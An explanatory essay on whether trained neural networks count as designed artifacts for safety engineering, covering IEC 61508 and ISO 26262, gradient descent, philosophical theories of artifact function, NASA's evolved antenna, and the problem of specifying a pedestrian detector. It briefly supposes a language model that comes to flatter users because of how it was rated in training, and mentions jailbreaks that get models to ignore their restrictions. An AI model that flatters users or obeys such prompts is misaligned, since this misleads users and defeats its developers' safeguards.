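# Is a trained neural network a designed artifact in the sense safety engineering assumes?

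## How safety engineers assure a component, and how a network is trained

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, plants and vehicles from harming people, property or the environment. Its methods developed around components that somebody designed. An engineer states what a part must do, chooses or builds a part that does it, works out how the part can fail, and keeps the evidence for an assessor. To make a neural network, engineers instead set up a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and a computer program adjusts those values until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Whether the result is a designed artifact in the relevant sense depends on what safety engineering assumes. One conventional component is enough to illustrate most of those assumptions.

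### From a hazard to a requirement

The component is a pressure trip, a device that senses dangerously high pressure and closes a valve. Easton's *Safety Integrity Verification and Validation of a High Integrity Pressure Protection System* works through one example from start to finish. A compression plant sends sour gas (natural gas containing poisonous hydrogen sulphide) at about 550 bar into lines leading to injection wells, whose maximum working pressures are only 385 to 450 bar. If the pressure controls fail, the excess pressure can burst tubing weakened by wear. The casing around the tubing may then rupture and release the gas near workers.

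A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm, in this case overpressure in the tubing. The project used a hazard and operability study to find hazards and their causes. In such a study, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if pressure, flow or temperature deviated from its intended value.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standard in this field, defines functional safety in its basic guide (IEC (2004)) as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety, and so does the pressure trip. Heat-resistant insulation on the motor guards against the same hazard as the sensor, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs. If safety equipment of the functional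 kind fails, engineers want it to fail predictably, and preferably harmlessly. *Assessment of High Integrity Instrumented Protective Arrangements* (King (2008)) assesses trip valves at a British chemical site that move to their safe position by themselves if the compressed air that operates them runs out.

The engineers must now decide what the trip has to do and how dependably it has to do it. IEC (2022) gives a model for stating the first: to prevent a vessel from rupturing, a named valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. That valve relieves pressure, whereas Easton's shuts the source out, but Easton's requirement can also state a condition, an action and a time limit. Easton's requirements also cover test intervals and what the system should do when it detects a fault in itself. Under the standard, engineers must determine all of this fully before they start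 the design. The result is a specification, which states what a component must do for every input in its scope, regardless of how it is built.

The required dependability comes from a calculation. For each cause *i* of the overpressure, the engineers take its expected frequency *f*ᵢ and multiply it by the probabilities *p*ᵢⱼ that the existing independent safeguards fail. They add up the results and divide by the accident frequency *f*ₜₒₗ that the company or the government is willing to tolerate:

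RRF = ( Σᵢ *f*ᵢ · Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ ) / *f*ₜₒₗ

The ratio is the risk reduction factor the trip must provide, and its reciprocal is the highest acceptable probability that the trip fails when needed. The standard sorts these factors into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, and each level after that is ten times as demanding, up to SIL 4 at 10,000 to 100,000. In IEC's example, a function with a factor of 80 reduces deaths from about one in ten years to about one in 800 years. Easton's trip fell in SIL 2, so it may fail on at most one demand in a hundred.

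Engineers measure failure "on demand" only for functions that act no more than about once a year, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. For functions that act more often or continuously, they state a failure rate per hour.

### Design, calculation and the safety case

Easton's design has three pressure transmitters, a logic solver (a small, dedicated safety computer), two solenoid valves and one large gate valve. The logic solver triggers a trip when any two of the three transmitters read high pressure, so a single faulty transmitter can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. Either solenoid valve alone can then slam the gate valve shut.

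Each of these parts has a documented reason. The gate valve isolates the well, which needs isolating because of the overpressure listed in the hazard analysis. Engineers use the term traceability for documented links like these, which run from each hazard through requirements and design to the implementation and its tests. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers in civil aviation have to demonstrate traceability at every step of refinement. The same discipline applies to software. A program's functional specification states that if condition ψ holds when the program starts, condition φ will hold when it stops. Engineers can also deduce from φ what would count as undesired behaviour. For the most critical aviation software, testers must make every decision in the code, and every condition inside each decision, take each of its possible outcomes.

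Engineers usually draw the whole process as a V. The left side runs down from the hazard analysis through the safety requirements and the system design to the design of each part. At the bottom, engineers build the parts and write the code. The tests run up the right side, and each checks the work against the level opposite: the parts against their own designs, the assembled trip against the system design, and the installed trip against the safety requirements. The right side includes both verification and validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which establishes that engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which establishes that they built the right system.

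To verify the integrity level, Easton estimates how often the hardware will let the plant down. For three transmitters of which two must agree, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

PFD ≈ (λ*T*)² + βλ*T*/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures in one transmitter that its self-checks miss, *T* is the time between full tests, and β is the share of failures that hit several transmitters at once, through dirt, say, or a shared calibration mistake. The squared term stands for two transmitters failing independently, the β term for a single cause that takes them out together. For one make of transmitter Easton lists λ as 366 failures per billion hours. With a test every three months and Easton's β of 0.125, the independent term comes to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the shared-cause term to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, some eighty times larger. King found the same lopsidedness across a whole trip: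 0.00005 from independent failures and 0.00157 from shared causes. Anyone who had left out the shared causes would have thought the trip about thirty times better than it was.

Easton's total for the complete trip is 0.00932, just under the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. The single gate valve is the largest contributor. Adding a second one in series would cut the total by a third, to 0.00621.

This arithmetic covers random failures, which come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times but at a measurable rate. Systematic failures come from flaws in specification, design or production, and they recur whenever the same triggering conditions do. For example, if the set point in the logic solver is wrong, it is wrong in every copy, every time. Easton's full equation has a term for systematic failures, but engineers normally leave it out because they have no verifiable data for it. They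 rely on process instead: competent people, reviews, and a prescribed sequence of work from first concept to decommissioning, which the standards call the safety lifecycle.

That leaves a lot for process to cover. Of 34 control system incidents that IEC cites, 44 percent had their primary cause in the specification, another 15 percent in design and implementation, and only 15 percent in operation and maintenance. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995 (Britain's regulator, HSE, reissued it in 2003 as *Out of control*), but it helps explain why standards writers pay so much attention to paperwork done before any hardware exists.

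The last product is the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon course on software with machine learning, describes splitting a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the trip, the main claim might be that overpressure will not rupture the well casing more often than the tolerable frequency. The smaller claims would include that the hazard study was thorough, that the probability of failure is under 0.01, and that the logic solver's software matches its requirements. Before the trip goes into service, an experienced functional safety engineer judges whether it is fit for purpose.

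### What the two standards cover

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for this way of working. It applies in any industry to safety functions performed by electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and its examples range from railway signalling to radiotherapy machines. The first three of its seven parts contain the general, system and software requirements, and the other four contain definitions, examples and guidance. Some industries have derived their own versions. Easton follows the version for process plants, IEC 61511.

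The second edition, from 2010, is still current. Voting on the general part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, with requirements only at the hazard and risk analysis stage and references to guidance elsewhere. In the software part, IEC (2026) has moved the traceability requirements from the individual phases into one table for the whole software lifecycle.

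ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles other than mopeds. In place of SILs it has automotive levels from A to D. Engineers derive the level by judging how severe the injuries from a hazardous event could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen, and how well a driver could still avert the harm. Level D is for events that could happen in common driving conditions and could easily kill, with little the driver could do to avert the harm.

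ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO (2026) opened a ballot in October on a draft of the next edition's part on supporting processes. The draft's scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which is roughly how well they work when they have no faults. Separate, newer standards cover learned components, whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data.

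### How a network gets its weights

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each layer has, and how the units connect. Once the architecture is fixed, the weights determine what output the network produces for each input. A large network has billions of weights.

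To train the network, engineers need examples and a measure of error. Suppose that the *i*-th example has input *x*ᵢ and desired output *y*ᵢ, and that *f* with weights *w* is the network. The loss function averages the error ℓ over all *n* examples:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

Gradient descent makes this number smaller. The computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply (this list of slopes is the gradient, ∇*L*), and then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

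*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

The step size η is called the learning rate. In practice, the computer estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, and it takes thousands or millions of steps.

A network with a single weight shows how training sets a weight. Let the output be *w* times the input, let the only example be input 2 with desired output 6, and let the error be the squared difference, (6 − 2*w*)². Starting from *w* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weight to 2.6, the second to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The value 3 comes from the example, the choice of squared error and the rule for taking steps, not from someone typing it in.

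The pedestrian detector is a network of this kind. It takes a camera image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a label and a probability, which a vehicle's control system uses to decide when to brake. People produce the desired outputs by drawing a box around each object in every training image and assigning it a class, as the National Academies describe. The loss has one component for badly placed boxes and another for wrong labels. A common choice for the label component is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. *Safety* describes a matching hazard in which a delivery robot on a sidewalk is "going too fast while not recognizing pedestrians". A wrong prediction by the detector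 could cause this, but so could a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes.

A network can achieve low loss on its training examples by memorising them. So engineers keep some examples out of training and measure the trained network's error on this test set. That error estimates how often the network will be wrong on new examples of the same kind.

A general-purpose language model, the kind of network behind a chat assistant, goes through several rounds of training. In the first, the input is a stretch of text, the desired output is the next word or word fragment, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. No one has to label the data, because the next word is already in the text. This round produces a text predictor. If its input is a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common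 in the training text.

Later training turns the predictor into an assistant. Engineers first continue gradient descent on sample conversations that contain the kind of replies they want. Then they have the model produce several answers to the same request, and people, or another model, mark the better ones. The engineers usually use these judgements to train a second network to score answers. They then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. This process is called reinforcement learning, and it reinforces whatever earned reward. The finished model has no single intended task. The same weights may be used to draft a letter, answer a question about the dose of a medicine, or operate other software.

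For both the detector and the language model, engineers choose the data, the objective (the loss or the reward), the architecture, and the settings that steer training, such as the learning rate, which Goodloe calls hyperparameters. The starting weights are usually random, and the optimizer, the program that carries out gradient descent, sets the final ones. Engineers also write the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but none of that code describes a pedestrian, and it would run just as well with the weights of a different network. Goodloe describes this by saying that "the data is the algorithm".

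### Six assumptions behind the pressure trip

Even in conventional engineering some of the following assumptions hold only approximately. IEC concedes in its basic guide that electronic and programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. It reserves the full-strength version for "low complexity" systems, for instance a limit switch that cuts the power to a motor. With that allowance, the case for the pressure trip depends on these six:

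1. The function has a specification. Before design begins, someone can write down what the component must do for every input in its scope.
2. Behaviour traces to parts. For each requirement, an engineer can point to the hardware or code that meets it, and for each part, to the requirement that it serves.
3. Wrong behaviour is a malfunction. When the trip does harm by staying open, it has failed to do what it is supposed to do. (What fixes what a thing is supposed to do is a question on which philosophers have rival accounts.)
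4. Engineers can list the failure modes. A transmitter can read low and a valve can stick, and an analyst who knows the parts can write out such possibilities in advance.
5. Engineers can calculate failure rates and the benefit of redundancy. Parts of one type fail at a measurable rate, and the share of failures that strike several of them together is open to estimate.
6. The functional envelope, meaning the full range of behaviour that the component can show, including its ways of failing, is fixed in advance. The gate valve can close, stay open, leak or close when it should not, and no new use of the plant will add to what it can do.

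## What counts as a designed artifact, and whether a trained network does

All six assumptions presuppose that somebody designed the trip. Somebody also made the pedestrian detector, and will be held responsible if a car using it runs someone over. But its makers never decided what any particular weight should be, so it isn't obvious that "designed" means the same thing in both cases. Philosophers have long argued about what makes something an artifact and what gives it a function. Their theories accept neural networks more readily than a safety engineer should.

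### Made on purpose

Philosophers usually define artifacts as objects that people make intentionally for some purpose. This definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* credits to Risto Hilpinen, goes back to Aristotle and has three conditions. The making must be intentional, which excludes the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. It must modify some material, which excludes a stick that someone throws for a dog. And the maker must have a further purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone tears up paper for no particular reason.

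A trained network easily meets the conditions about intention and purpose. The condition about material is harder to judge, because weights are numbers rather than wood or steel. But some philosophers count software as an artifact, and every working copy of a network is also a physical state of a memory chip. In *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) quote a stricter formula from Hilpinen, under which an artifact must satisfy "some type-description" included in the intention that brought it into existence. The detector satisfies the description "a network that draws boxes around pedestrians", and Hilpinen's formula doesn't require that description to mention the weights.

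The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks the definition is useless for serious theory because all three of its conditions come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples for two of them. People who keep walking the same line from the kitchen to the vegetable garden wear a path without meaning to, and it may look exactly like one that somebody made deliberately. A stone used as a hammer loses fragments at the first blow and eventually becomes round, with no obvious moment at which it started to count as modified.

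Sperber uses domesticated plants to discuss purpose. He argues that seedless grapes still have a biological function, though their lack of seeds makes them look purely artificial. The fruit attracts people, who propagate the vine, so the plant spreads just as it would if birds ate the grapes and dropped the seeds. The grape's biological function and its usefulness to the grower therefore depend on each other.

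Training a network closely resembles breeding seedless grapes in one respect: the engineer and the grower both select for a result without specifying the mechanism that produces it. The grower propagates the vines that come closest to seedless, but doesn't write their genes. Similarly, an engineer who wants a detector chooses a loss function and lets an optimizer adjust the weights. But the vine had functions before anyone cultivated it, while the detector's random starting weights had none, so by that measure the network is more of an artifact than the grape. The engineer can also state the target as a number and rerun the whole process with different data, which no grower can do.

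Domestication also shows that people can depend on things nobody designed in detail. A grower trusts a vine because many vines of the same variety have behaved the same way for a long time, but a detector in a new car model has no such record.

Hilpinen dealt with blurred boundaries by naming the cases in between. One of his categories is "residue", meaning unintended by-products such as sawdust. Hilpinen applied the term to whole objects, but it is also useful for describing a language model's behaviour. The first round of training produced the text prediction that developers wanted, but also a tendency to answer questions with more questions, which nobody wanted. So a network can be an artifact even if a good deal of its behaviour is residue.

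Amie Thomasson adds that something belongs to an artifact kind only if it is "the product of a largely successful intention" to make a thing of that kind. The maker must also have a substantive concept of the kind that largely matches the concept of any earlier makers. The detector's engineers meet these conditions. They know what earlier detectors did, can specify the detector's inputs and correct outputs, and can measure how far they succeeded with the test set. A network that drew boxes around lampposts and ignored people would be a failed attempt, so on Thomasson's account it wouldn't be a pedestrian detector.

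The language model also passes Thomasson's test, but the result is less informative. Its developers set out to make a general assistant and largely succeed, but their concept of an assistant leaves most of its behaviour open. Thomasson doesn't require a more detailed concept. A maker's concept can include a thing's shape (a tripod) or how people should treat it (they wash a sponge and throw away a paper towel), and the maker need not understand how the thing works inside.

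### Structure on one side, function on the other

*The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002) comes closer to what engineers do. It treats a technical artifact as a designed physical structure that realises a function, and the function depends on people's intentions. Both the structure and the intentions have to be described, because a complete physical description of the gate valve includes its mass, steel and movements but not the fact that it *ought* to close, while a complete description of what the plant's owners want leaves out whether the steel can hold 550 bar. Kroes and Meijers think the hard problem is how the two descriptions fit together, and they expect to find the answer in the practice of designing.

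*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) applies this account to machine learning. The structural side consists of the training sample, the training engine (the optimizer) and the learned model. The functional side has two levels: the task, such as classification, and the goal outside the network that the task contributes to. The detector's task is to output boxes with labels, and its goal is to let the car brake in time. The language model's task is still fairly clear, since it generates text, but it has no goal of this kind until somebody puts it to use.

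So a network has both natures, but it lacks most of the connection between them. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011) summarises Jeroen de Ridder's view that an explanation of an artifact should show how its physical make-up enables the behaviour its function calls for. An engineer can give that explanation for the pressure trip in a paragraph: two transmitters read high, the logic solver releases a solenoid valve, and the gate valve slams shut. For the detector, an engineer can list every weight and report that the network finds most pedestrians in the test images, but the list doesn't explain how the network finds them, at least not without further research into its internal parts.

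Vaesen objects that the dual-nature account reduces people's intentions to function. The example is the Tricho System, which a Dr Geyser developed in the 1920s to remove unwanted hair. Clients had their faces X-rayed for four minutes at a time, often weekly for months. The machine performed its function well, but it also gave clients radiation burns and skin cancer, and American regulators banned it in the 1940s. Vaesen concludes that people expect artifacts to do certain things and also *not* to do certain others, and that the second expectation doesn't belong in the function. An electric shaver should not cause cancer, electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and anyone who tried to write all such prohibitions into its function would never finish.

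A shaver's maker can leave the list of prohibitions unfinished because the shaver's construction already rules out nearly everything on it. The same is true of the trip. Prohibitions matter much more for a language model, because a model that can write a helpful letter can also write a threatening one.

### Who gave the network its function

Karen Neander's theory requires the least of the designer. An artifact gets its function as soon as a designer selects it for an effect that the designer "believes or hopes" it will have. A shoe becomes a hammer when its owner decides to pound in a nail with the heel. On this theory, the detector's function is to find pedestrians, and the engineers gave it that function when they picked it from the several networks they had trained. They didn't need to know that it would work, only to hope so. The language model gets a new function whenever someone selects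 it for a new purpose, as when a developer selects it as an assistant, a clinic to answer questions about doses, or a student to draft a letter.

Theories of this type have trouble separating what an artifact is for from what people happen to do with it. This matters little when someone uses a shoe as a hammer, but it is a practical problem for the language model, because a safety assessor needs to know whether the clinic is using the model for its function.

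Ruth Millikan does make that separation. An item's proper function is what it is supposed to do, and it can be direct or derived. A *direct* proper function comes from history, when people kept reproducing earlier items of the kind because those items had a certain effect. A *derived* proper function comes from whatever produced the item, if the producer has the function of making things for a purpose. Millikan's example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been. The shade has no history, but it is for camouflage because the colour-changing mechanism has the function of camouflaging the animal. Human intentions work like the mechanism. If someone sets out to build a completely new type of can opener, its derived function is to open cans, even if it can't open them.

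The first pedestrian detector therefore had a derived function, which came from its engineers' intention. Later ones also have a direct function, since manufacturers copy and improve detectors because they find pedestrians. Neither function requires anyone to know how the network finds them. On Millikan's theory, the network may also derive a function from the optimizer, which is itself a device for producing other things and whose direct target is a low loss on the examples. If the people who labelled the images made a consistent mistake, that target differs from what the engineers intended, and both have some claim to determine what the network is for.

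Suppose a developer repeatedly keeps the version of a language model whose answers users rate more highly, and users give high ratings to flattery. After several generations, flattery would arguably be one of the model's direct proper functions under a historical account of function, even though nobody intended it.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas begin with a "use plan," the designer's account of how someone should use an artifact to reach a goal. The detector's plan might be to mount the camera at a certain height, feed images to the network, and brake when the probability of a pedestrian in the car's path exceeds a threshold. The designer has to communicate the plan to users and justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justifying it requires knowing what the artifact's physical capacities cause.

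This is the only one of the four theories that requires the designer to know something about why the artifact works, and the detector's engineers may not know enough. They have excellent evidence that the plan succeeds on images like those in the test set. If that evidence counts as justification, the detector has its function in full. If the designer must also understand the mechanism, the detector has a function only in a weaker sense, as something people have found to work. The language model fits the theory less well, because most of its use plans come from users, and its developer can't have justified a plan that a user has just thought up.

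Beth Preston drops designers' intentions as a separate source of function and recognizes two kinds of function. Proper functions come from history, as in Millikan's direct case. System functions come from the causal role a thing plays in a larger system, so a dinner plate with the proper function of holding food can have the system function of catching water under a potted plant. Inside a car, the detector has the system function of giving the controller people's locations. In a shop, the same network might count customers. System functions are the natural way to describe what the language model does, because its role depends almost entirely on the software and the institution around it.

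Preston's theory creates a problem for an assessor. A new prototype has no history of reproduction, so under the theory it has no proper function until it has succeeded often enough for people to copy it, but safety engineers have to state the function before the first unit goes into service.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats advanced AI systems as layered artifacts whose ends come from outside. Hardware supports a trained model, the model supports a service, and the service operates inside an institution. This helps organize a language model's many functions, because people can impose a different end at each layer. These ends can conflict. For example, a developer may want a model that keeps users talking, while the clinic that rents it wants short, correct answers about doses.

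The theories differ on where the detector's function comes from and how much its designer must know, but they give it roughly the same function, whereas they give the language model different ones. Purpose is therefore a much weaker starting point for assuring the language model than for assuring the detector, whatever one's view of how either network got its weights.

### Having a function and having a design

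None of this shows that a network does what it is meant to do. Preston uses the term "phantom functions" for functions that an artifact could never perform. A fertility talisman, for example, is an artifact by any of the definitions above, since people make it intentionally, from modified material, for a purpose, but it has no effect on fertility.

Safety engineering needs a design to explain the system's behaviour. From Easton's drawings and parts data, an engineer can work out that the trip will still operate if one transmitter sticks, but not if the gate valve jams open. Engineers can make such predictions even for conditions that no one has tried. The detector's engineers also have documents (the architecture, the training data, the loss, the optimizer's settings). From these they can predict that the network will make few errors on images like the ones in its training set, but they can't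 work out what it will do with a man pushing a wheelbarrow through sleet.

The contrast between the gate valve and the detector holds despite an argument by the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel that seems to dissolve it. Vogel argues that every artifact depends on processes its builder didn't design and doesn't fully understand, so building requires "black boxes all the way down". The engineers who specified the valve didn't design the crystal structure of steel, but what they don't understand is below the level at which they work. They know how strong steel is and how it corrodes, because people have measured both for a very long time, and they combine parts whose behaviour they know. In the detector, the black box is the part that finds pedestrians, and no engineer assembled that function from familiar parts.

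The difference also affects what counts as the same artifact. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identifies an AI system by its technical function and the standards of trustworthiness it must maintain. By that criterion, a detector can remain the same system after retraining, even if every weight has changed. Manufacturers talk about products this way, but the rule would be dangerous for an assessor because an explanation of the old weights' behaviour may not hold for the new ones.

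### An antenna that nobody drew

If networks were a problem simply because a computer search produced them, other products of search should have the same problem. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, for example, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an antenna that NASA flew on its Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each of them, and makes new candidates by varying the best.

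The mission's requirements came first. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. At every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the vertical, its gain, which measures how strongly it transmits in a given direction, had to be at least 0 decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Its standing wave ratio, which measures how much signal bounces back at the connection (1 means none), had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

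The engineers then chose what the search could explore. They settled on a wire antenna with four identical arms, and described an arm as a series of building steps, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. They scored each design in a simulator by multiplying three components, with lower scores better:

*F* = (standing wave score) × (gain error) × (number of angles with too little gain)

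This is recognisably a loss function, and the search did for the antenna what gradient descent does for a network.

While the first antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission changed to a much lower orbit, and the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels between 0 and 40 degrees. Linden and colleagues could see that the old shape would not do. Four identical arms arranged symmetrically transmit nothing straight up. So they switched to a single arm, banned branches because branching wires had proved hard to make accurately, and rewrote the score. At most angles, a gain *g* now earned this penalty, before weighting:

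penalty = 0 if *g* ≥ 2; 2 − *g* if 0 ≤ *g* < 2; 2 − 3*g* if *g* < 0

A gain of 1 decibel is penalised 1 point, and a gain of −1 decibel is penalised 5 because it falls below the mission's minimum of 0. An added component rewarded even gain all the way round, since the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute. The team had a new antenna in less than a month, and measurements in an echo-free chamber at a NASA centre confirmed that it met the requirements.

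The evolved antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and Linden and colleagues describe it as a structure that "expert antenna designers would not likely produce". A contractor had also designed an antenna by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38 percent efficiency, and a pair of evolved ones reached 93 percent. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the engineers had at first run two evolutionary algorithms, which encoded and scored designs differently, and built the best antenna from each. Both antennas met the original requirements.

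Finding the antenna by automated search did no harm here, for several reasons. The required function existed independently of the search and could be measured with instruments. The conditions of use were two frequencies and a range of angles. The gain of an antenna only a few wavelengths across can't change abruptly between neighbouring angles, so closely spaced measurements also cover the directions in between. Engineers can also explain the finished antenna's behaviour with ordinary electromagnetic theory, which is how they knew that the four-armed version would fail in the new orbit.

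The detector was also found by search, but it has little else in common with the wire. Its engineers can write "find pedestrians" as a requirement, but they have no instrument that detects pedestrians independently of people's judgement. They can't test every kind of image it will be given, and success on one image doesn't guarantee success on another that looks similar to human eyes. They can compute its output for any image exactly, as the simulator could for the wire, but they have no theory for predicting which kinds of image it will get wrong. The language model is even less like the wire, because its developers had no list of mission requirements to start from.

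### Grown or built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms that produce the model's output emerge from these, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but can't predict the exact shape of the branches. Ordinary software does things because a person programmed it to do them, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another.

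Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the point more bluntly in their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted". In the online resources for Chapter 2, they write that AIs "violate many assumptions" that people usually make about human inventions.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, had already criticised this way of talking. Kroll considers it a category error to call a computer system inscrutable, because doing so treats the machinery as what needs explaining, when the people who built and fielded it had reasons for thinking it fit for a purpose. Others can ask the makers for those reasons, including what the system was meant to do, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they checked the result. They can also study inputs, outputs and consequences from the outside. Kroll particularly objects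 to treating a system's effects as unforeseeable, like some sort of pollution, because this excuses failures in advance.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Amodei lists what developers control, and Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism. But Kroll argues on moral grounds that it is "malpractice" to deploy a learned system without working out what it should capture and whether it does.

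Kroll and Amodei disagree about how much the lack of a mechanistic explanation matters. Kroll thinks that careful validation and experiment do much more to make software understandable than detailed explanations of mechanism do. Amodei thinks that without such explanations developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. He gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, which people can currently discover only by trying them.

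The strongest argument for Kroll's position is that calling a network "grown" does little to excuse its developers. They choose the data, the objective and when to release it, whereas a plant's owner didn't choose its genome. The antenna came out of a process at least as blind as gradient descent, yet its makers could say exactly what it had to do and prove that it did. Engineers can also read and change every weight in a network. Amodei's essay describes researchers who found more than 30 million interpretable concepts in one medium-sized model and could strengthen or weaken them at will. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so engineers still lack the equivalent of a design drawing, but they have rather more control over a network than a gardener has over a plant.

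The best counterargument is that being answerable for something is different from being able to predict it. A dog's owner is answerable for its bites without having designed the dog. Kroll's case also depends on the claim that makers must have judged the system fit for some purpose. That holds for a detector, but the developer of a general-purpose model releases it before most of its uses exist, so for many of them there was no judgement of fitness to examine. Kroll could answer that whoever puts the model to a use has to make that judgement. That seems right, but a clinic that does so knows far less about the model than its developer does.

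I think those who say networks are grown are right about how such systems come about, and Kroll is right about who must answer for them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, holds both positions. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the distinguishing feature of AI as an implementation that is "learned, rather than designed". Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a system, but the FAA finds that in a large network the links from higher-level requirements down to the implementation "are broken". The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on the field states that assurance for machine learning can't rely on traditional methods.

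On responsibility, however, the FAA is as strict as Kroll. It wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a person, because calling an AI a "copilot" blurs who is responsible for a flight. The system's designer and the AI's developer are responsible for its performance and must be able to show that it is acceptable. The FAA also separates *learned* systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in flight. A learned system can go through assurance before use, and every retrained version has to go through it again. The existing rules require that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures stay within acceptable limits. The FAA thinks these rules should be adequate for learned systems, but that the detailed guidance on software and hardware is not. The rules suit a camera system that looks for a runway,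 which is the aircraft counterpart of a pedestrian detector. Before they could be applied to a general-purpose language model, someone would have to specify its intended function.

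## Whether a trained network has a specification

A specification needs more than an intended function. "Find pedestrians" describes the detector's purpose, but not what it must output for each image. The pressure trip has a complete specification, as do some trained networks, but the pedestrian detector has only part of one. For general-purpose language models, developers have written long documents that resemble specifications, but it is much harder to check a model against them.

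### Why "recognise a pedestrian" resists a specification

ISO 26262 needs complete specifications because engineers working down the left side of the V model check each level of requirements against the one above. If a requirement doesn't cover some class of inputs, the engineers working below it have nothing to check their design against for those inputs, and they can't connect the component's behaviour there to any hazard in the safety case. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarises the principle behind the standard: developers must work rigorously enough to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but they don't have to measure a program's error rate. Most of that rigour consists of checking work against specifications.

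Spanfelner and colleagues, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems, argued that perception breaks this chain, and Salay and Czarnecki adopt the argument. A car drives among people, so its software has to recognise human categories such as *pedestrian*. There is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that examples have to supply the rest. If an engineer defines a pedestrian as an upright human figure on or beside the road, the definition excludes a person in a wheelchair and a person who has fallen over, but includes a life-size image of a person on a bus shelter poster. Each repair introduces another category that needs its own definition. The detector's input is a grid of brightness values, and nobody has managed to define any of these categories in terms of those values.

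Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that specification has several levels, and a learned component lacks only one of them. Engineers can state the top level ("identify pedestrians") and trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. They can specify the training data in detail and check the images they collect against those requirements. They can also write down partial properties. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, software can reject any detection that implies a taller one. The missing level is the one in between, which would give the right output for each image.

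Salay and colleagues also suggest that a standard could require conventional programming for any function that can be fully specified, and reserve machine learning for functions like perception. If manufacturers follow that advice, safety engineers will encounter networks mainly in functions whose specifications are incomplete.

Salay and Czarnecki give several reasons why a training set can't supply the missing level, even though it pairs images with right answers. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. IEC's one-sentence requirement for a relief valve applies to every pressure rise the vessel will ever undergo, whereas a million labelled images give right answers only for those images, which may not be representative of other cases. Dangerous cases, such as a child running out between parked cars, are rare in the data because they are rare on the road. Conditions change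 after engineers have collected the images. A network may also fit details peculiar to the training images.

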